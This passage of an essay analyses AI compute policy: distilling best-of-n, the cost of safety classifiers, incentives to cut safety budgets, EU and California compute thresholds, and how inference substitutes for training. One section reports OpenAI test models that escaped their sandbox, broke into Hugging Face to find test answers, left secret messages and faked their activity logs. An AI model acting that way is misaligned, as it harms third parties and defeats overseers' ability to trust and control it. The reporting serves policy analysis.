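This is the same trade-off between reward and divergence as before, with ln *u* as the reward and λ = *n* − 1. The value of ln *u* is −4.6 at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th, so the model gains much more by avoiding its worst answers than by improving good ones. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the same reward and conjecture that it is harder to hack than an ordinary one.

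BOND, from Google DeepMind, also trains in rounds. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already behaves like best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so ten rounds would imitate best-of-1,024. In a summarisation test, training towards a fixed *n* of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving the proxy reward, while training in rounds kept raising it. For its Gemma 1.1 models, Google used a version that samples only three answers per question in each training step. Reward hacking remains possible, as Sessa and colleagues acknowledge, so someone still has to decide when to stop training.

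Training a model to imitate best-of-100 keeps only part of the gain. Amini and colleagues did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then scored the results with a larger reward model not used in training. Best-of-100 itself scored highest, and their model came closest to it. In one example, the original model's summary scored 3.08, the distilled model's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18, so distillation kept 61% of the gain. Conventional reinforcement learning scored 4.59, keeping 25%. One summary is very weak evidence about the average, and I wouldn't expect the share to be the same for safety or for much larger models.

 

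Distillation also removes the company's ability to adjust. With best-of-n, the company can draw more answers to risky questions, switch to a better reward model or go back to *n* = 1 the same day. A distilled model's behaviour is fixed and includes the reward model's mistakes. In the invented blind-spot example, best-of-100 returned a bad answer 4.9% of the time. A model that imitated it perfectly would return bad answers at the same rate with a single draw, and switching off the reward model would no longer help.

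On the other hand, a distilled gain stays in the weights when someone downloads them, and a tester who examines the model alone will see it. Further training can still remove it. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 more steps of training on harmless examples undid safety training.

### The break-even point

Distillation has a one-off cost *F*, while best-of-n costs extra on every answer. If generating an answer costs *g* and scoring it costs *s*, distillation pays for itself after

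$$\frac{F}{n(g+s)-g}$$

answers. Suppose that *n* is 16, each answer costs $0.002, each score costs $0.0002 and distillation costs $100,000 (all invented). Best-of-16 costs 16 × $0.0022, or $0.0352, while the distilled model costs $0.002. The extra cost is $0.0332 per answer, so training pays after about 3 million answers. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Answers needed |
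|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million |
| The distilled model still needs best-of-4 to match the quality | 3.8 million |
| The company was using best-of-4, not best-of-16 | 15 million |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper, but distillation doesn't | 30 million |
| The company uses best-of-16 only for the riskiest 5% of requests | 60 million |

A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach 3 million answers, the break-even point, in under an hour. But the count starts again whenever the company changes its base model or wants different behaviour. If that happens every two months, the service needs about 50,000 answers a day to break even. The formula also assumes equal quality, which may be optimistic given the summarisation results.

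A cheaper option leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran an expensive model on 500 simulated household tasks and stored its steps. A cheaper model then received relevant examples in its prompt and proposed three actions at each step. If the three differed, the expensive model took over for that step. The stored examples cost $29.50, and the cost per task fell from $0.059 to $0.024, so the savings covered the cost of the examples after 843 tasks. The system succeeded on 96% of tasks, compared with 89% for the expensive model alone. On harder tasks involving everyday apps, it cut costs 3.5-fold but kept only 79% of the expensive model's accuracy. These tests measured capability, so they don't show whether safe behaviour would also transfer.

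### What filters add

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In 2025, Anthropic reported that running a model with the first version took 23.7% more compute than running it unguarded. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

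Some attacks can be detected only by reading the request and the answer together, so Anthropic tried a single, larger classifier that reads both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this increased compute by 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the increase is relative to the older filters. If those filters added 23.7% to the model's compute, the larger classifier added about 36%.

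Anthropic then reduced the compute in two steps. First, it had a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, read everything and pass roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. That takes about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and more efficient software and newer classifiers saved more. Second, it replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the model already produces as it writes. For a model with 46 layers and an internal width of 4,096, a probe takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The final system passes 5.5% of traffic to the check that uses more compute.

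| System | Compute, relative to the older filters | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single larger classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds roughly 1% to the model's compute. The system that used the least compute also had the fewest serious failures per attack attempt, so Anthropic did not save compute by accepting weaker protection. But a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses the model through the developer's service can't build one and would have to pay for a separate classifier.

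### How fast prices are falling

Cheaper inference reduces all of these bills, but estimates of how fast its cost is falling differ enormously. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, on the cheapest model to have reached each of a series of score levels. This cost reflects both the model's price per token and the number of tokens it used. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average weighted towards the more precise estimates was 32,000-fold, largely because of one score level where the early price came from o1, an expensive model that used many tokens. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold.

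| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Cost of a $1,000 job a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | Cost of running the index at a given score | 73-fold | $14 |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | 9-fold to 900-fold | $1 to $111 |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given benchmark score | 5-fold to 10-fold | $100 to $200 |
| *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) | Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | $480 |
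| The same paper | Buyer's price per completed task | None | $1,000 |

The largest price drops apply to a buyer who needs only a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest model that offers it. *The Price of Intelligence* found that prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Buyers' costs per task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower token prices. A company that relies on best-of-n also has to calibrate *n* again and repeat any distillation when it switches models.

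Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord's argument that scaling up reinforcement learning mainly helps models make good use of longer outputs, which adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. For safety compute, lower prices reduce the total bill, but if generation and scoring get cheaper at the same rate, best-of-16 in the example still costs 17.6 times as much as a single answer.

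### The incentive to cut the budget

A provider that uses sampling, search or filters for safety pays for extra compute on every answer, and it can often cut that cost by changing a setting users can't see. It therefore has an incentive to do so when its servers are busy, on cheaper subscriptions, or where customers want fast answers.

The program that Huang, Damani and colleagues built shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to make a product less safe. It chose a method and a number of samples by weighing expected accuracy against penalties for tokens and delay. As the penalties rose, it switched from beam search to methods that use less compute, and it drew fewer samples. A similar program that allocated compute for safety would reduce protection whenever compute became scarce.

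In the painkiller example, the chance that all *n* answers lack the warning is 0.8ⁿ, so one more answer reduces it by 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ. Suppose each extra answer costs $0.0022 to generate and score, and a missing warning costs the company $0.10 on average in complaints and lost business. The company then does best with *n* = 10, which leaves 11% of users without the warning. If compute costs triple at busy times, the best *n* falls to 5, and 33% of users miss the warning. If the company instead counted each missing warning as a $10 loss because of the harm to users, it would generate 31 answers normally and 26 at busy times, and at most 0.3% of users would miss the warning. The problem is therefore worst where the provider bears little of the cost of a bad answer.

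Some evidence suggests that cost affects which safeguards companies use. Cunningham and colleagues write that the compute overhead and refusals of the first Constitutional Classifiers "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Anthropic responded by making the filters cheaper, which is the best outcome of this kind of pressure. This doesn't show that any provider has cut a safety budget to save money. Even visible changes in live systems are hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's lower default effort for Claude Opus 5.5 may save compute, but the newer model may also need less reasoning to do the same work.

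Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the figures. Safeguard classifiers would be listed separately, at 4% of the total in an invented example. This would make a sudden cut easier to notice, but the percentage alone would be a poor measure of safety. For example, Anthropic's filters became harder to break while the compute they added fell from about 24% of the model's own compute to about 1%.

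## What the compute thresholds in law count

The previous section covered the compute a model uses while answering questions. Laws that use computing power to decide which AI models to regulate instead set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has legal duties. A company can multiply its inference compute by sixteen without getting any closer to that threshold.

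The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York. Training Qwen3-8B took an estimated 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the EU threshold and a sixtieth of the state threshold.

### The European Union

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but otherwise it must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

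The counting rule is in Recital 111, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the EU law that guide how courts read its articles. As quoted in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a US law journal, the total covers compute used for "the activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model before deployment. The recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the list isn't exhaustive, and reinforcement learning is clearly intended to enhance capabilities.

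This count is broader than most published figures. The same article notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, so a model that outsiders estimate to be just below the threshold may be above it by the legal count.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above this threshold that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer has lighter duties, such as documentation. The guidelines also treat further development by the same company, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

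### California and the states that followed

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

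| Computation | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning before release | Counts, though not named | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| The developer's own fine-tuning after release | Outside the recital's wording, but the guidelines treat it as part of the same model | Counts |
| Training a separate reward model that only ranks finished answers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
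| Generating answers for users | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

SB 53 places duties on two groups of developers. The first group is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. These developers must publish a short report when releasing the model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

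Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using such models internally. The penalty clause applies only to these developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation.

The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the 10²⁶ test. This leaves a gap when companies split the compute between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which seems to make the result a frontier model. But on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used enough compute itself to meet the test.

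*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

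*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the California and New York laws place obligations only on model developers. The second painkiller company, which draws sixteen answers from someone else's model and picks one, would have no duties under either law.

The United States also briefly had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

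### A billion questions that don't count

By the 2*N* rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate each token, so generating sixteen candidate answers of 1,000 tokens each takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Doing this for a billion questions takes 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold, not counting the compute used to score the candidates.

Suppose the developer trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After the model answers a billion questions, training and inference together come to 1.22 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal count is still 9 × 10²⁴, so the model stays below the EU's threshold.

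Adding the two would be a bad rule, though, because total inference compute mostly measures how popular a service is. A service that gave a single answer to each of 16 billion questions would also use 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its users would get only the reference model's ordinary behaviour. Compute per answer, which does affect behaviour, is sixteen times higher in the first service.

The count also depends on how the developer uses the answers. If the developer generates the same 16 billion answers before release, keeps the best one for each question, and trains the model on those, the EU also counts the 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate them, because the answers are synthetic training data. Training on a trillion tokens of the best answers adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This brings the total to about 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

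A company can cross the compute threshold by distilling best-of-16 into the weights, but not by running best-of-16 for every user, even if the two products behave almost identically. This is strange from a safety point of view, since the distilled behaviour is easier to inspect.

Neither version comes near California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 would certainly count the training on winning answers, but it is less clear whether "fine-tuning" includes generating them. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data could reach different totals depending on the reading.

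*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. This is true of the thresholds that trigger legal duties, but the duties themselves can cover a model in use. SB 53's frameworks have to cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight, and the EU requires developers to track serious incidents after release. The omission therefore matters most for models below the threshold, because a larger inference budget can change what they do without triggering any duty. How much training compute inference can replace is a separate, empirical question.

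### Most Claude models fall below 10²⁶

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were still below it.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model is below the compute threshold, the law doesn't require a risk framework that covers it, a transparency report at its release or a report when something goes wrong with it, though Anthropic may publish all of these anyway. The whistleblower provisions are broader and protect staff at a frontier developer who work on serious safety risks and warn of catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, whatever the training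 compute.

Anthropic sells small, cheap models alongside its strongest ones, so "most" could be below the line even if the strongest are all above it. The disclosure also doesn't establish that inference compute allowed the others to stay below it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ about two and a half years later, without any extra inference. Distillation from a larger model could have the same effect.

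LawAI, a legal research institute, lists algorithmic efficiency, distillation and inference scaling together as reasons why regulation may eventually need to cover models below a threshold. To separate their effects, someone would need to run the same models at several inference budgets and compare them with models that had more training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had reasoned it might hold the answers to the test. The attack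 involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

California did not require OpenAI to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

It is tempting to assume that Snow meant 10²⁶. But SB 53 has two separate tests for incident reporting. The model has to be a frontier model, and the event has to be a critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

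1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such risks by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury.
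4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply within an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Nobody has publicly reported deaths, injuries or close to $1 billion of damage from the break-in, so the first three don't apply. These limits exclude most cyberattacks, however much compute went into the model.

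The fourth is harder, though KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording seems to exclude only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the purpose of the test. The dispute would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a phrase that SB 53 does not define.

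The Office of Emergency Services evidently took a different view. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This explanation concerns the kind of incident, and it fits the statute without reference to training compute.

Compute could have been a second reason. If the models involved were below the 10²⁶ compute threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a far worse event, because the law only encourages reports for such models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her statement conflicts with the estimates Carnegie reported.

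This incident provides little evidence about whether a training threshold misses the effects of inference, although the agents used inference compute and, unlike the public configuration, ran with their filters off. On the most natural reading of the law, OpenAI would still not have had to report the break-in if the model responsible had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

The remedies that followed mostly address reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing during deployment as well as training, according to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety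 framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wider reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, but it would not affect models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations unless the new reporting duty also covered them.

### The case for a cheap first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update the threshold. Training compute works as a filter because it roughly tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can check it afterwards. Defenders of thresholds generally don't treat them as a measure of danger.

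Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold leaves out small developers. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. That is more than a university laboratory can afford, and too much for a company to spend by accident.

Inference compute would be a much worse filter on these grounds. Anyone with a few dollars can generate sixteen answers to a question. Usage can change from hour to hour, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn how much compute its users use. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to prefer simple ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour training compute, whatever its faults as a measure of risk.

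Verification is harder in practice than in theory, though. Even Epoch AI's confident estimates have a factor-of-three margin, so a model that it puts at 5 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, a range that includes California's threshold. An inspector would need the developer's records to determine which side the model falls on.

Training compute indicates something about a model's capability but very little about how well it is aligned. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which it said SB 53 would not cover. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A compute threshold can therefore miss a moderately capable model with weak safeguards and cover a stronger one with good safeguards. That may be acceptable if the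 worst harms require the strongest models, which is the assumption behind SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk.

The EU can partly address such cases through Article 51, which also lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission could therefore designate the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in the billion-question example if tests showed that it was dangerous when given tools and a large inference budget. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

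California has no equivalent. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the Legislature can enact it. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require another law.

The EU can use its power only after someone notices that an unregistered model deserves attention, and the evidence may exist only inside the companies that run it. The decision also applies to the model itself, so it is poorly suited to cases where the danger comes from one company's configuration and everyone else uses the same weights harmlessly.

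### A 10²⁵ line for the United States

Anthropic supports a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in US law, the same as the EU's. David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump appointed as White House adviser on AI, opposes it.

McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for the lower threshold of 10²⁵. A law meant for the most advanced models is hard to defend if it misses most of what a leading developer released in a year. The lower threshold would also cover many more models. Epoch AI had identified more than thirty above 10²⁵ by June 2025, when only a handful were thought to exceed 10²⁶.

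The objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover too many developers. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will keep falling. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Whether a lower threshold would have that effect depends largely on the duties attached to it. Under SB 53's design, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have the light burden of publishing a short report and disclosing serious incidents. Requiring every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP to pay for independent audits would be a much heavier burden.

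A lower threshold would need updating too. If better algorithms keep doubling the value of training compute every nine months, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would make up for about two and a half years of progress, or less if progress is now faster. The lower threshold would cover more models with large inference budgets, but only because of how much compute was used to train them. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain outside the law, whether it generated one answer per question or a thousand.

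## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP weakens the case for compute thresholds only if a large amount of inference compute can make it perform like a model trained with much more compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord argued that this could happen. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times its usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both the EU and California thresholds.

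The example roughly follows a rule of thumb, in which all quantities are orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

$$\text{effective training} = \text{training} + 0.7 \times \text{extra inference}$$

Earlier research that Ord cites found that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 extra order of magnitude of pre-training compute. At 0.7, four extra orders of inference count as 2.8 orders of training, which raises a model from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶·⁸, close to 10²⁷. The full range puts the model anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

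Multiplying inference compute by 10,000 is cheap if someone does it rarely. A 500-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹² FLOP, so 10,000 of them take 8 × 10¹⁶. The $2-an-hour chip from the previous section would do this in 200 seconds, for about 11 cents. The real cost would be higher, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. Doing the same for a billion questions would cost over $100 million. Ord therefore expects the threat to appear first in a small number of important tasks.

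Ord also gives the main objection, which is that many ways of using extra inference compute reach a plateau where adding more doesn't help, and raising that plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference compute might waste most of it. On the other hand, OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. In the February essay, Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance by compute thresholds. In the October 2025 revision, he wrote only that inference scaling would "complicate" this governance, and added that the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training compute.

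### Inference used to make training data

Ord separately considers how a developer can use a lot of inference compute to produce training data for a stronger model. For example, the developer can distill best-of-n into a new model, apply extra inference to that model, and repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows how far a model can improve by repeatedly training on the results of its own search. It started from random play, and each round trained the network to predict the moves that tree search had chosen. After 40 days, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, so the network had learned much of what the search had found.

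There is less evidence that the loop works for general language models, whose answers are harder to score than a game of Go. Ord noted in October 2025 that no lab had visibly succeeded, and that the process might plateau early or need ever larger models. Ruiloba Portilla found only that the preconditions are in place. Models are getting smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year, and small models can generate data with little compute. But this trend has a simpler explanation, because *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* found that a developer that expects to sample many answers should train a small model on far more data than usual, whether or not it uses the loop.

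At least one developer, Microsoft AI (2026), pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data and tried to remove AI-generated content from its sources. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, so synthetic data is also less of a loophole there than using more inference compute after release.

### The exchange rate and its limits

The best-known estimates of the trade-off come from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who compared several techniques in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results in orders of magnitude. The table below converts them into multiples.

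| Technique | Largest saving in training compute | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to reduce training compute by about one order of magnitude in exchange for increasing inference compute by somewhat more than one. Ruiloba Portilla gives their range as one to two orders of magnitude.

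No single technique in the table matches Ord's example, which requires cutting training compute 1,000-fold in exchange for a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. Repeated sampling reaches the 1,000-fold saving when answers are easy to check, but it needs a million times more inference. Epoch AI notes that techniques can often be combined. Combining tree search with sampling when answers are hard to check would cut training compute 400-fold for about 1,100 times more inference, if the two gains multiplied in full. They may not, because both techniques choose among candidates, and sampling has less to add once tree search has found the good ones.

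Researchers show the trade-off by plotting training compute against inference compute and drawing a curve through all the combinations that reach the same score. A hypothetical example shows why the curve is L-shaped. Suppose a perfect checker can recognise the right answer to a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a model needs 1/*p* attempts on average.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts needed |
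|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10²⁴ | 1% | 100 |
| 10²⁵ | 10% | 10 |
| 10²⁶ | Nearly 100% | 1 |
| 10²⁷ | Nearly 100% | 1 |

Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times more training cuts the inference needed by a factor of ten. Below that range, the curve is vertical because the model never finds the answer, however much inference it uses. Above it, the curve is flat because the model still has to write one answer, so more training saves no inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the useful range often covers a few orders of magnitude. With a flawed scorer instead of the perfect checker, the curve would become steep sooner as training compute falls, since best-of-n can get worse as *n* grows.

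Commercial developers also have a reason not to replace too much training compute with inference compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If using ten times as much compute on training cuts inference compute to a tenth, the lab can switch to 10 units of each and reduce its total from 101 to 20. The developer of a popular service should therefore use more compute on training. Using little compute on training and a lot on inference makes sense for someone with a few valuable tasks, which is also the case that worries Ord.

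### Public benchmark runs

In an August 2026 post, Ruiloba Portilla looked for these curves in real data by combining public test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covered four benchmarks: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

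As models from every half-year period in the data used more tokens, their scores rose and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and, on most benchmarks, peaked at a larger number. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget.

Each of these curves joins different models, so a plateau doesn't necessarily show that extra tokens have stopped helping. It might only mean that the models that write the most aren't the best ones. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, so it doesn't test best-of-n.

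To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a difference of about 14-fold, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The post incorrectly gives it as 1.4 orders, which would be 25-fold, so inference is a somewhat better substitute in this comparison than the post says.

Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because a smaller model uses less compute per token (by the 2*N* rule). If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between model size and data, the model gets about 3.2 times larger. The less-trained model would then write 14 times as many tokens but use 3.2 times less compute on each, for a total of about 4.5 times as much inference compute. If the two models were the same size and differed only in training data, it would use 14 times as much. The estimate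 also compares models from different developers and dates, so better training methods could account for part of any gap.

gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger model had about nine times as much training compute. They have 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so a token from the larger model takes only 1.4 times as much compute, and token counts are a fair guide to inference compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every inference budget.

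How much each model gained from longer reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. If the larger model gains more from each increase, the smaller one falls further behind as both reason for longer. This suggests that inference replaces training least effectively on hard, long tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it is most effective there.

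Each of these slopes comes from two points, low and high reasoning effort, according to the post's appendix, though a figure caption mentions three. Two points are too few to show a plateau or estimate the noise.

### Long agent runs

Most of those benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one go. Agents that work for hours, use tools and test their own results seem to keep benefiting from much larger amounts of inference compute.

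The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave agents hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A full-budget run cost about $10 on average. In a separate test with simulated networks, AISI saw no plateau in performance up to 100 million tokens.

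Larger token budgets also raise estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Increasing the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14.

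Outside hacking, the results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the inference budgets on several public benchmarks well beyond the usual limits.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
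| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
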